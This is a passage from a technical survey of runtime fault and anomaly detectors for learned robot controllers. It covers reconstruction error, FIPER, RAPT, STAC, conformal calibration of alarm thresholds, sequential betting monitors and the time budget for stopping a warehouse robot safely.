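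Comparing redundant sensors is the best defence against the photograph of empty floor, because the camera shows a clear aisle while the scanner detects a surface three metres ahead. The comparison also catches a frozen video, whatever the robot's speed, provided that something in the aisle has moved relative to the robot since the last good image.

A disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong, whereas three sensors allow a majority vote. Sensors may also fail together, as when dust blocks both the camera and the scanner, or someone knocks the bracket that holds them. They may also disagree while both are working. If a scanner's beam passes above the forks of a pallet truck, the scanner will report free space while the camera reports an obstacle, and both will be correct. Designers therefore have to restrict the comparison to what both sensors can detect.

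### Reconstruction error

Physical models and redundant sensors check a few numbers, such as a distance. Checking a whole image requires a description of what normal images look like, which an autoencoder can learn. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. After training on ordinary images, it should rebuild similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly.

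In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos uses a variational autoencoder, which draws several slightly different codes for each image x. The detector rebuilds an image x′ from each code and computes the squared error ‖x − x′‖². It then finds the fraction of ordinary images, held back from training, that had an error at least as large. If that fraction is tiny for several rebuilt images, the input is probably unfamiliar. The method needs plenty of ordinary images but no physical model or examples of faults.

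Koutsoukos tested the detector on a simulated emergency braking system. One network estimated the distance to a stopped car, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning applied the brakes. The braking car started about 100 m away at 90–100 km/h and had to stop one to three metres short. Training covered rain levels of 0–20 out of 100. The simulated rain changed the images but not the tyres' grip, so heavier rain tested only perception. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that heavier rain could cause distance errors large enough for a collision, and that the detector ran about as fast as the networks it monitored.

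This work produced some of the early detectors for disturbed observations in systems with a reinforcement-learning controller. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression*, Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (2020) scored each image together with the distance the network had estimated from it, to detect images that an attacker had altered. Later detectors used sequences of readings and the controller's features and actions instead of single images.

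The results depend heavily on the kind of novelty. In a simulation of a car steered by a single network, attackers painted two black lines on the road to cause a traffic violation, and Koutsoukos reports that the attack was detected in all 105 episodes. On airport photographs, a detector trained on aircraft and vehicles picked out images of people with an AUROC of about 0.85. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen novel image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

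Autoencoders also rebuild fine detail poorly, so a rack covered in small printed labels might raise the score even if the labels have no effect on the controller. Koutsoukos multiplies the error by a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that influenced the controller's output. That should reduce false alarms, but if the controller ignores a pallet truck, the map may also give the truck little weight, and the detector could miss it.

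For the warehouse robot, reconstruction error might catch a greasy lens. It would miss the frozen video, because the last good image still looks ordinary. It would also miss a convincing photograph of empty floor, but might well raise an alarm at the unfamiliar wrapping.

### Distance in the controller's own features

A detector can avoid rebuilding images by working with features, the numbers a neural network computes from an image on the way to its output. Koutsoukos also describes deep support vector data description (deep SVDD), which trains a network φ to map ordinary images close to a fixed centre c. The score for an image x is the squared distance ‖φ(x) − c‖². Computing the score takes one pass through the network, which is less computation than rebuilding several images.

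Other detectors reuse the controller's own features. For example, *FailBench* (2026) lists VLA-FAIL, which uses a Mahalanobis distance, the earlier formula for z with features in place of measurements.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, chose random network distillation for their detector, FIPER. It works in three steps:

1. Set the weights of a network g at random and never change them.
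2. Train a second network f to reproduce g's output on observations from successful runs.
3. While the robot works, use the gap ‖f(o) − g(o)‖ as the score.

The network g has no meaning in itself, but f can learn to copy it only where it has training data, so the gap between their outputs tends to widen on unfamiliar observations. Both networks receive features from the controller's image encoder, which has already learned to discard much of what the task does not need, such as changes in the background. Römer and colleagues found that raw images worked significantly worse. Using the encoder's features also let them train f on only 10 successful runs for each real robot task.

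The drawback is that the score cannot reflect anything the encoder discards. An encoder trained to steer between racks may produce nearly the same features with and without a thin cable across the aisle, in which case neither the controller nor the detector will react to the cable.

### Learned predictive models and RAPT

When a machine's motion is hard to capture in equations, a learned predictive model can replace the physical one. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to monitor a Unitree G1 humanoid, checking sensor readings from the robot's own body, such as its joints, 50 times a second.

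RAPT learns from normal motion in simulation. Its network has a memory of recent readings and outputs an expected value μ and a variance σ² for every sensor channel. For most tasks it reconstructs the current reading, but for walking at a commanded speed it predicts the reading from the previous one and the last action. The score for a channel with reading o is its negative log-likelihood:

ℓ = ½ log(2πσ²) + (o − μ)² / 2σ².

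The second term is half the normalised squared residual, but with a variance that the network has learned. A channel that always varies a lot can therefore deviate further before its score rises.

RAPT raises an alarm if any channel's score far exceeds its highest score during calibration, or if the mean score over all channels is too high. An optional range check sets fixed limits on each reading. The single-channel test matters because an average can hide a local fault. If 100 channels normally score 1 and one of them jumps to 21, the mean rises only to 1.2. Munn and colleagues found that using the worst channel instead of the mean improved detection by 14.3 per cent.

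They first compared RAPT with four other detectors in simulation, on 15 kinds of fault in four tasks. They set every detector to raise false alarms in 0.5 per cent of normal episodes. RAPT then detected 67–75 per cent of the faulty episodes, depending on the task, against 30–44 per cent for the best alternative, a recurrent autoencoder called LSTM-VAE. On the real robot they recorded 63 faulty runs and 15 normal ones:

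| Detector | Faulty runs detected (of 63) | False alarms (of 15 normal runs) |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT with range check | 56 | 1 |
| RAPT alone | 54 | 1 |
| LSTM-VAE | 18 | 2 |
| Deep SVDD | 18 | 9 |
| Isolation Forest | 16 | 2 |

RAPT's lead in detection is too large to be due to chance. Its false alarm rate is much less certain, because one false alarm in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 28 per cent. The tests also used only one robot, for short periods.

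Many of the faults were physical, including pushes, collisions, extra loads and failed motors. RAPT detects a problem once it affects the robot's body, which may be too late for a camera fault. If a warehouse robot's camera froze, the robot would roll smoothly towards the pallet truck, and its joint and wheel readings would look normal until the impact.

Calibration can also make the detector miss faults. Munn and colleagues set the thresholds for the hardware tests from three one-minute runs on the real robot, so that constant differences from the simulation would not raise alarms. The detector would also treat any constant fault present during those runs as normal.

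### Uncertainty and inconsistency in the chosen actions

A detector can also measure the controller's output. Many recent robot controllers are generative policies, which can produce several different plans from the same observation. FIPER draws between 30 and 256 short plans at once, and its second score, action-chunk entropy, measures how scattered they are.

Römer and colleagues use entropy because variance can be misleading. Suppose half the plans pass one metre to the left of a pallet and half pass one metre to the right. The sideways position has a variance of 1 m², although both routes are good. If the plans were scattered evenly across the two metres between those routes, many would hit the pallet, yet the variance would fall to 0.33 m². Entropy ranks the two cases correctly. With eight equal bins across the width, it is log 2 ≈ 0.69 for the two clear routes and log 8 ≈ 2.08 for the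 even scatter.

A controller's plans can also be inconsistent over time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) measures this with a score called STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency). If the controller plans 16 steps, carries out four and then plans again, the old and new plans overlap for 12 steps. STAC samples many plans at both times, computes the statistical distance between the two sets over the overlapping steps, and adds up these distances over the run. A robot that keeps switching between passing left and passing right will get a high score.

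Action scores need no model of the surroundings, but they need a controller that can produce a range of plans. Sampling these plans also takes time, which *SAFE* (2025) describes as a significant burden for large models in real-time control. A controller can also be wrong without being uncertain. Munn and colleagues note that learned policies may keep acting confidently in conditions they were never trained for. With the frozen video, for example, the same image will keep producing the same plan to drive ahead.

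### Why novelty is not the same as danger

The main objection to novelty scores is that an unfamiliar observation need not lead to harm. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, demonstrate this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. The pole must stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. They define a safety margin over the next 20 steps as

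ρ = min over those steps of min(12 − |θ|, 2.4 − |x|),

where θ is the pole's angle in degrees and x is the cart's position. The system is safe as long as ρ stays positive.

Lin and colleagues trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of the altered settings, the cart's motion differed greatly from the training data while the safety margin stayed high. The controller still worked well with a different mass, but it did worse in stronger gravity and with some pole lengths, so novelty was sometimes a useful warning.

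Failures are also common in familiar conditions. *EqC* (2026) lists slipping contacts, blocked views and accumulating control errors as frequent causes. In one data set used by Römer and colleagues, a controller tried to push a T-shaped block to a target in 150 ordinary runs and in 150 with a block of a different size or shape. It succeeded in 40 per cent of the ordinary runs and 29 per cent of the altered ones. A perfect novelty detector, which flagged every altered run and no others, would have caught only about 54 per cent of the failures and raised a false alarm in about 42 per cent of the successful runs.

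A faulty run may also look normal at first. In another task, a robot arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape. The researchers sometimes twisted the rope around its own axis, which changed how it bent. The problem was not visible in the first images and appeared only after the robot had put down one end and the rope began to spring back.

### FIPER and combined scores

To avoid false alarms from harmless novelty, FIPER sums the novelty score and the action entropy separately over recent steps, and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. If the robot meets an unfamiliar object but still has a clear plan, its action entropy stays low and it carries on.

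Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, three simulated and two on real robots. The controllers had learned by imitating people, and the detectors learned only from successful runs. The table shows averages over the five tasks:

| Score | Failed runs detected (%) | False alarms in successful runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to clusters of features (PCA-kmeans) | 99 | 76 |
| Likelihood of features (logpZO) | 55 | 16 |
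| Random network distillation on actions (RND-A) | 43 | 20 |
| Plan consistency (STAC) | 52 | 17 |
| FIPER's novelty score alone | 89 | 55 |
| FIPER's action entropy alone | 92 | 44 |
| FIPER, both required | 92 | 35 |

Requiring both scores cut the false alarm rate from 44 to 35 per cent without losing detections. But most of that improvement came from one task, pushing a chair under a table, where the rate fell from 40 to 7 per cent over just 20 test runs, including both failures and successes. In the three simulated tasks it fell by only one to three percentage points. The evidence therefore supports using action entropy more strongly than it supports combining it with novelty.

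False alarms in a third of successful runs would also be too many for most robots. When Römer and colleagues let either score raise the alarm, they detected every failure, but 95 per cent of successful runs triggered false alarms. When they used a stricter, constant threshold and raised the alarm only if both scores crossed it, false alarms fell to 13 per cent of successful runs, but they detected only 59 per cent of failures.

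### Sentinel and the two ways of failing

Agia's monitor, Sentinel, combines STAC, which detects erratic behaviour, with a second detector meant to catch confident mistakes. The second detector is a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images and video. It uses a description of the task and a video of the run so far to check whether the robot is making progress.

STAC handled novelty well in a simulation where two robots closed a box. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the controller still succeeded in 41 per cent of runs. A score based on distance in the controller's own features raised false alarms in all of these successful runs. STAC raised them in only 7 per cent and detected 99 per cent of the failures.

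STAC did much worse when the robots failed in a consistent way, for example by stalling or drifting off, and detected only 44 per cent of such failures in simulation. Adding the vision-language model raised detection to 93 per cent but also raised the false alarm rate by seven percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, Agia tested 10 failed and 10 successful runs. STAC alone caught eight failures and the vision-language model alone caught nine. Together they caught all 10, with one false alarm.

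GPT-4o, the vision-language model Agia used for the warehouse robot, was too slow for emergencies. It took 14 seconds on average to answer, and the robot would travel 21 m in that time. Newer models may answer faster, but accuracy is also a problem. *FailBench*, which evaluated 13 failure detectors, traces many of their errors to difficulty telling physical contact from the general movement of objects.

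The two studies disagree about how accurate STAC is. On the T-shaped block, Agia reports a balanced accuracy above 90 per cent, while Römer and colleagues obtained 71 per cent using Agia's recorded runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. One difference is that Römer and colleagues summed the scores over recent steps instead of the whole run. They argue that a whole-run total detects failures mainly because failed runs last longer.

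*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a run's length alone can reveal whether it failed. In one of the paper's robot benchmarks, successful runs ended after a median of 13 planning steps, while failed runs continued to the limit of 28. Counting steps separated the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. With only the first five steps of every run, four detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.63, close to guessing. Comparisons of detectors should therefore include a baseline that measures only elapsed time.

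### Scores tied to failure and to the safety limit

Another way to avoid treating every new scene as a fault is to train the detector to recognize failure itself. *SAFE* does this for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. It trains a classifier on the model's internal features from both successful and failed runs. This requires collecting failures first, which is hard to do safely when a failure means hitting a person.

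*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) uses the controller's internal activity to estimate how far the task has advanced. It raises an alarm when progress falls behind that of normal runs, so it doesn't require failed runs. The method was weaker on a task with coffee beans, where failures could happen by chance and were visible in only a small part of the image. *OLED* (2026) compares video from an external camera with a description of the task, so it needs no access to the controller.

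For a constrained agent, failing the task and breaking the safety limit are different events. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) marks a failure as starting when the robot makes an obvious mistake or gets stuck badly enough to need help. A robot that drops a box has failed in this sense, perhaps without endangering anyone. Conversely, Liu and colleagues' simulated car, when attacked, broke its safety limit while earning more reward than usual. A monitor trained to recognise poor task performance would probably have rated those runs as unusually good.

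Lin and colleagues' monitor comes closer to what a constrained agent needs. It predicts the safety margin ρ from the system's expected motion and raises an alarm if the margin may become negative. But it assumes that the robot's state, the map and the obstacles are known without error, so a frozen camera would mislead it just as it misleads the classic Simplex switch.

The error in the estimated state is a more suitable target. The fallback plan in the previous section is valid as long as that error stays within the tolerated set, regardless of how the image looks or how well the task is going. During testing, engineers can measure the true distances with survey equipment, label every image on which the error was too large, and check which scores rise on those images. With these labels, harmless wrapping counts as normal and a convincing photograph counts as a fault. *RESCUE* (2026) adds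 that a monitor's value depends on the intervention its alarm triggers, so the tests should include the fallback.

For the warehouse robot, such tests would probably support using several scores: a residual between camera and wheels to detect frozen video, a comparison with the laser scanner for the photograph, and a feature distance for grease on the lens. FIPER's rule of requiring agreement between scores would be wrong here, because each fault may raise only one score. Any single score must therefore be able to start the fallback, which means their false alarms add up. If each score raised a false alarm on one image in 10,000, the three together could stop the robot up to 86 times in a shift.

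## Setting the alarm threshold and counting the cost of false alarms

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more faults but also stops the robot more often when nothing is wrong. Published false alarm rates are a poor guide to choosing a threshold unless it is clear whether they are per observation, per run or per shift.

### Why a rate per observation misleads

The warehouse robot processes 288,000 images per shift, so a detector that raises a false alarm on one image in 10,000 will raise about 29 per shift, or one every 17 minutes. The threshold of 9.21 in the residual example has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, so it would produce 2,880 false alarms per shift.

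Suppose a delivery mission takes five minutes, or 3,000 images. If errors on different images are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the mission is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26.

A false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent per image interrupts a quarter of all missions. To interrupt only 1 per cent, the detector could raise at most one false alarm in about 300,000 images.

However, errors on neighbouring images are rarely independent. Sunlight through a roof window might dazzle the camera for three seconds and push 30 images in a row over the threshold. If all false alarms came in bursts like this, there would still be about 29 per shift on average, but they would cause only about one stop. A robot whose route passes the window might also stop every sunny afternoon while the others never did. Engineers therefore have to count stops over complete missions, because they can't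 work out the number from the false-alarm rate per image.

*Progress Probes $P^2$* defines the false alarm rate as the probability that a successful run triggers an alarm at any point, P(T ≤ H | the run succeeds), where T is the time of the first alarm and H is the maximum length of a run. For a monitor of perception faults, the condition should instead be that no such fault occurs, whether or not the robot completes its task.

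### How many alarms are real

Suppose the warehouse detector raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal missions. Over a shift of 96 five-minute missions, that is about one needless stop. Suppose also that a perception fault occurs in one mission in 1,000 and the detector catches 95 per cent of these faults.

In 100,000 missions there will be 100 faults, of which the detector catches 95. The other 99,900 missions will produce 999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are real. In general, if q is the chance of a fault per mission, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate per mission, the share of real alarms is

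q(1 − m) / [q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f].

Catching every fault would raise the share of alarms caused by real faults from 8.7 to only 9.1 per cent, while cutting false alarms to 0.1 per cent of missions would raise it to 49 per cent.

Tests of detectors tend to include many failures, so a larger share of alarms are real than would be on a robot that rarely fails. On average, FIPER detected 92 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 35 per cent of successful runs. At those rates, 72 per cent of alarms would be real if half of all runs failed, but only about 0.3 per cent would be real if one run in 1,000 failed.

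Frequent false alarms can also lead workers to reset the robot without checking it, and developers to suppress automatic braking to avoid needless stops. Still, an alarm that is usually wrong can be worth having if missing a fault is much worse than stopping needlessly.

### Weighing a needless stop against a missed fault

Let p be the probability that a fault has occurred, given the observations so far. Let C_false be the cost of a needless stop, and C_miss the extra cost of missing a fault instead of detecting it. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_false, and staying silent has an expected cost of pC_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when pC_miss > (1 − p)C_false, which gives

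p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a needless stop wastes one minute of work and a missed fault does as much harm, on average, as losing 500 minutes, the robot should stop whenever the probability of a fault, p, exceeds 1/501, or about 0.2 per cent. If 9 per cent of a detector's alarms are real, the average probability of a fault when it raises an alarm is well above this threshold.

The share of all alarms that are real can be a misleading guide to whether to lower the threshold further. Suppose a lower threshold would raise detection from 95 to 97 per cent and false alarms from 1 to 5 per cent of missions. Over 100,000 missions, it would catch two more faults and cause 3,996 more needless stops. About 1.9 per cent of all alarms would still be real, but only 0.05 per cent of the additional ones would be. The change is not worth making because that is below the 0.2 per cent needed to justify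 it.

Engineers can't apply the rule directly to an anomaly score, because the rule requires a probability. To convert scores into probabilities, they would need to know how often faults occur at each score, which is hard to estimate when a robot has a fault only once in 1,000 missions. This is one reason to set thresholds by error rates instead.

A constrained agent raises a further difficulty, because it accounts for lost time and harm separately. A needless stop mainly reduces its reward, while a collision adds to its safety cost. The expected safety cost per mission is roughly

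C_normal + q·m·C_missed + [q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f]·C_fallback.

C_normal is the cost of normal operation, including any limits the agent breaks while its observations are good. C_missed is the average harm from a missed fault, and C_fallback is the average harm from one use of the fallback.

With the warehouse figures, the robot misses a fault in 0.005 per cent of missions and uses its fallback in 1.09 per cent, which is 219 times as often. If each use of the fallback does more than 1/219 of the harm of a missed fault, the fallback does more total harm than the missed faults. A warehouse robot that stops in an aisle probably does much less harm than that. A humanoid that may fall on someone might exceed that level, and a more sensitive detector could then make the robot more dangerous.

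A sensible alarm threshold for a constrained agent is the one that causes the fewest needless stops while keeping the total safety cost within the budget. To find it, engineers need to know how the rates of false alarms and missed anomalies depend on the threshold.

### Calibrating on examples of faults

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that ranks a new score among earlier scores. It can guarantee an error rate however the scores are distributed. Sinha and colleagues use it to supply the timely alarm that the safety proof of Fallback-Safe MPC assumes.

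Their procedure has four steps:

1. Engineers run the robot repeatedly in the conditions they expect, with extra equipment that measures its true state. This equipment triggers the fallback as soon as the estimation error leaves the tolerated set E, so the calibration runs are safe too.
2. From each run with a fault, they keep only the anomaly score at the first faulty step. This gives n fault scores.
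3. In normal use, the monitor counts how many of the n fault scores are higher than the current score. If there are k of them, it computes (k + 1)/(n + 1), with a random rule for ties.
4. It raises an alarm if the result is at most 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the engineers choose.

The monitor thus stays silent only while the current score is lower than nearly all the scores that accompanied earlier faults.

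Successive images within a run resemble each other, so their scores are correlated. Keeping one score per run avoids this problem because separate runs can be independent. Only the first fault in a run matters here, because the safety proof requires an alarm by that step.

Suppose engineers have 99 fault scores and a new fault occurs under the same conditions. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. If the threshold is the fourth-lowest of the 99 recorded scores, the monitor misses the new fault only when its score falls in one of the lowest four places, which has a probability of 4 per cent. The general bound is slightly looser and includes a term for changed conditions:

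P(missed detection) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV(P, P′).

P describes the faults during calibration, and P′ describes those in use. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P′ assign to the same event. If TV is zero, engineers can get an overall bound of 5 per cent by setting δ to 0.05 − 1/(n + 1).

This δ must be positive, so n must exceed 1/0.05 − 1 = 19. With exactly 19 fault scores the monitor would always raise an alarm, so the practical minimum is 20. Even then, the monitor must raise an alarm at any score at or above the lowest of the 20. A single fault that scored as low as normal operation would set the threshold and could cause many false alarms.

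The method puts no limit on those false alarms. If the anomaly score were unrelated to perception faults, the bound on missed detections would still hold, but the monitor would stop the robot on almost every mission. The bound also applies only to the average miss rate over all faults. If seven kinds of fault were equally common, an overall miss rate of 5 per cent could mean missing 35 per cent of one kind and none of the others.

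### The taxiing aircraft

Sinha and colleagues tested the procedure in X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. An aircraft taxied along a runway at about 5 m/s and had to stay within 6 m of the centre line. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The fallback was to brake to a standstill, using only the speed measurement.

The network was trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings. On average, one test run in three included bad conditions, such as darkness, motion blur, rain or snow, which began after 13 to 19 seconds and worsened over the next five. An error of more than 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 m in distance from the centre line counted as a perception fault. The anomaly score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the same images.

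The researchers used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. The measured miss rate stayed below the theoretical bound at every setting. The false alarm rate, which they defined as the rate of stops in runs without a perception fault, was close to zero even when they set the bound on missed detections to 5 per cent. With that bound at 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80 per cent of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

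This is a good result from little data, since only about a third of the 100 calibration runs had bad conditions and could supply fault scores. But the test suited the method, because bad weather raised both the estimation error and the anomaly score, and the calibration and test runs had the same mix of weather. The false alarm rate is also uncertain. Even with no false alarms in roughly 600 clear-weather test runs, the true rate could be as high as 0.5 per cent, which would mean a needless stop every two shifts for the warehouse robot.

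The remaining stops, up to a fifth of the total, were unnecessary for safety. In some of these runs, the error may have exceeded the tolerated set but been too small to take the aircraft off the runway. Sinha and colleagues attribute such stops to their imperfect anomaly score and suggest tuning future monitors to detect only errors that lead to failure.

The method's main weakness is that it needs examples of the faults it is supposed to detect. Sinha and colleagues reply that engineers often know in advance that conditions will change and can do trial runs first, for instance before flying in Europe with an aircraft trained on American runways. They also point out that the guarantee depends on the number of examples and not on the size of the neural network, so calibration takes far less data than retraining.

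That answer is convincing for rain, but not for faults that nobody has thought of. The warehouse robot would need about 20,000 missions, or 208 shifts, to produce 20 faults naturally, so its engineers would have to stage them by smearing grease on the lens or freezing the video. Staged faults may differ from natural ones. If they do, the bound grows by the total variation distance between the two distributions, TV(P, P′), which Sinha and colleagues say nobody can bound tightly without further assumptions.

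### Calibrating on normal runs

Normal runs are much easier to collect, and the same ranking method can use them to limit false alarms. Engineers record the highest anomaly score in each of M normal runs, sort these maxima from lowest to highest, and set the threshold to the one in position (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. A new normal run's maximum is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most a δ chance of exceeding the threshold. Römer and colleagues prove that this limits the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the run. Agia likewise calibrates STAC on complete runs, because the steps within a run are correlated.

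The smallest false-alarm rate that M runs can guarantee is 1/(M + 1). A limit of 1 per cent per mission therefore needs at least 99 normal missions, or slightly more than one shift for the warehouse robot. Spreading them over several days would be wise, since missions on the same afternoon share the same light. Römer and colleagues calibrated each of their two real-robot tasks on only 10 runs, which cannot guarantee a rate below 9 per cent.

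The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With 10 runs and the threshold at the highest score, the average false alarm rate is at most 9 per cent, but about one set in 20 would give a true rate above 26 per cent. With 99 runs, that 26 per cent falls to 3 per cent.

Some detectors let the threshold change during a run, because normal scores often rise and fall as the task proceeds. This can keep the guarantee if engineers calibrate the whole curve at once, using each run's largest deviation from the average curve. It does not if they set the threshold separately at each step, since a run then has many chances to cross it. Römer and colleagues compared the options for FIPER:

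| Threshold | Guarantee over the whole run | Failed runs detected (%) | False alarms in successful runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | 59 | 13 |
| Curve calibrated as a whole | Yes | 72 | 16 |
| Separate threshold at each step | No | 92 | 35 |

Even the guaranteed thresholds produced more false alarms than intended. The measured false alarm rates were 13 and 16 per cent, averaged over target rates of 1 to 10 per cent. This is probably because most test runs involved deliberately altered objects or positions, and the guarantee covers only runs like those used for calibration. The researchers also trained the novelty score on the calibration runs, which the proof does not strictly allow.

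*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a monitor for a two-armed robot, calibrated on the highest smoothed score from each normal run. The paper also warns that wear, sensor drift, changed surroundings or a different operator can invalidate the guarantee. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) calls its false alarm level approximate because it omits the small correction that turns M into M + 1 in the formula.

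*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a whole curve and reports average results for false alarm limits of 15, 20 and 25 per cent. Those limits may be reasonable for comparing detectors, but on the warehouse robot even the 15 per cent limit would allow about 14 needless stops per shift.

Engineers can calibrate the threshold with both fault examples and normal runs. Fault examples give the highest threshold that keeps missed detections acceptable, and normal runs give the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms acceptable. If the second is higher than the first, no threshold satisfies both requirements, and the engineers need a better anomaly score or a wider tolerated error set. A wider set may require the robot to drive more slowly.

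### Guarantees for runs of any length

Calibration on complete runs works for missions of limited length, but a robot that patrols a building all day may have no natural end to its run. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) points out that a fault may begin only after a long normal period. The chance of a false alarm should still be small however long the monitor runs.

One solution treats detection as a series of bets. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets part of it on each observation looking abnormal. The odds are set so that its wealth cannot grow on average in normal operation. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/δ is then at most δ. To limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5 per cent, the monitor raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 20.

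Suppose each image from the warehouse robot has a 10 per cent chance of a high score in normal operation, whatever the earlier images looked like. The monitor bets a tenth of its wealth at odds of nine to one, so it multiplies its wealth by 1.9 after a high score and by 0.9 otherwise. In normal operation, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1. If a fault at the start of the run makes every score high, the wealth reaches 1.9⁵ ≈ 24.8 after five images, or half a second.

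A later fault takes longer to detect, because the monitor gradually loses wealth on its bets during normal operation. After 1,000 normal images, its wealth would typically be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and it would need about 52 high scores in a row to reach 20. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger et al., 2026) reduces this delay by holding back part of the initial wealth and using it to start new bets at regular intervals. In one of the paper's schemes, the hundredth bet starts with about 0.00006. If a fault began then, this bet alone would need 20 high scores in a row to reach 20.

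The guarantee requires the condition to hold "whatever the earlier images looked like". If sunlight makes high scores come in bursts, one high score makes the next more likely, and the monitor's wealth can grow without a fault. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), which concerns AI safety classifiers and not robots, identifies a related gap in its own monitor, which ranks every new score against the same fixed set of reference scores without a proof that this satisfies the condition. The paper therefore reports its false alarm rate as a measurement for the lengths tested, not a guarantee.

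The monitors in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) test whether a model correctly predicts the next observation from what has already happened, without assuming that the data are independent or that their distribution stays the same. They would suit the warehouse robot's residuals better than its image scores, because the robot has a model of its own motion but not of everything its camera might see.

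The monitor built by Giacobbe and colleagues tests a certificate, a function of the robot's state that should decrease on average if the system behaves as its designers proved. Their results show that weak faults can be hard to detect. When they reduced a simulated controller's commands by 5 per cent, three versions of the monitor raised the alarm in only 12 to 19 of 50 runs, although the certificate was invalid throughout. With a 20 per cent reduction, every version raised the alarm in all 50 runs, but the median delays ranged from 1,349 to 2,264 observations, which is more than two minutes at the warehouse camera's rate.

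*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test but resets the wealth to 1 at the start of each run. This limits the chance of a false alarm in each run, but the risk adds up over many runs. To limit the total risk, engineers can divide the allowed probability of a false alarm among the runs. For the warehouse robot to have at most a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm in 96 missions, the wealth in a mission must reach 96 × 20 = 1,920 before the monitor raises an alarm. In the example above, this would take 12 high scores instead of five.

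Cao and colleagues also vary the threshold during a run. A "patient" monitor requires more evidence at first, and an "impatient" one requires less. The impatient monitor reacts sooner but weakens the guarantee, raising the limit on false alarms from 5 to 13.6 per cent per run in their main experiments. They prove that no threshold schedule set in advance can drop below the standard level at any step and still guarantee the original limit in every case.

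They tried the monitor on a robot arm with a pretrained vision-language-action model. The arm performed three tasks while the researchers rotated its movement commands or pushed its hand with a constant force. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its brakes. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs (of 180) |
|---|---|
| No stop | 83 |
| Patient | 65 |
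| Standard | 40 |
| Impatient | 19 |

The impatient monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs, although its theoretical limit on false alarms was about 27 per cent. Stopping the arm reduced the number of completed runs only slightly, from 12 to 10 of the 180 faulty runs. In some of the runs that remained unsafe, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, which was too fast for the monitor.

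These experiments tested faults in the robot's movement, and the monitor received the robot's state directly. If the state were instead estimated from a frozen camera, the certificate would stay constant and the monitor's wealth would never grow. To detect perception faults, the monitor has to bet on the observations themselves. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) takes this approach for software that tracks objects in video, and its test likewise limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

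## Detecting a fault in time

An alarm that comes too late is no better than a missed detection. For example, in some of Cao and colleagues' runs, the robot arm left its workspace before the monitor could stop it.

### The time budget

Several things have to happen between the start of a perception fault and a safe stop. The sensor has to record faulty observations, the detector has to collect enough of them to raise an alarm, the computer has to process them, and the brakes have to engage. If these steps take T seconds in total, a robot travelling at speed v covers a distance vT before it begins to slow down. It then needs its braking distance as well, so with a braking rate b and a clear distance a, the condition is

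vT + v²/2b ≤ a.

At 1.5 m/s, the warehouse robot needs 0.75 m of its 1.5 m of clear floor to brake. It covers the other 0.75 m in 0.5 s. Suppose computing the anomaly score and engaging the brakes together take 0.2 s. That leaves 0.3 s for detection, and at 10 images a second the detector gets three faulty images.

The calculation assumes that the robot keeps a constant speed until it brakes, but a frozen image of clear floor might lead the main controller to accelerate. At 1.0 m/s with a delay of one second, the robot would need 1.33 m to stop. If it accelerated to 1.5 m/s during that second, it would need 2.0 m. Any speed limit used in the time budget must therefore hold whatever the camera shows.

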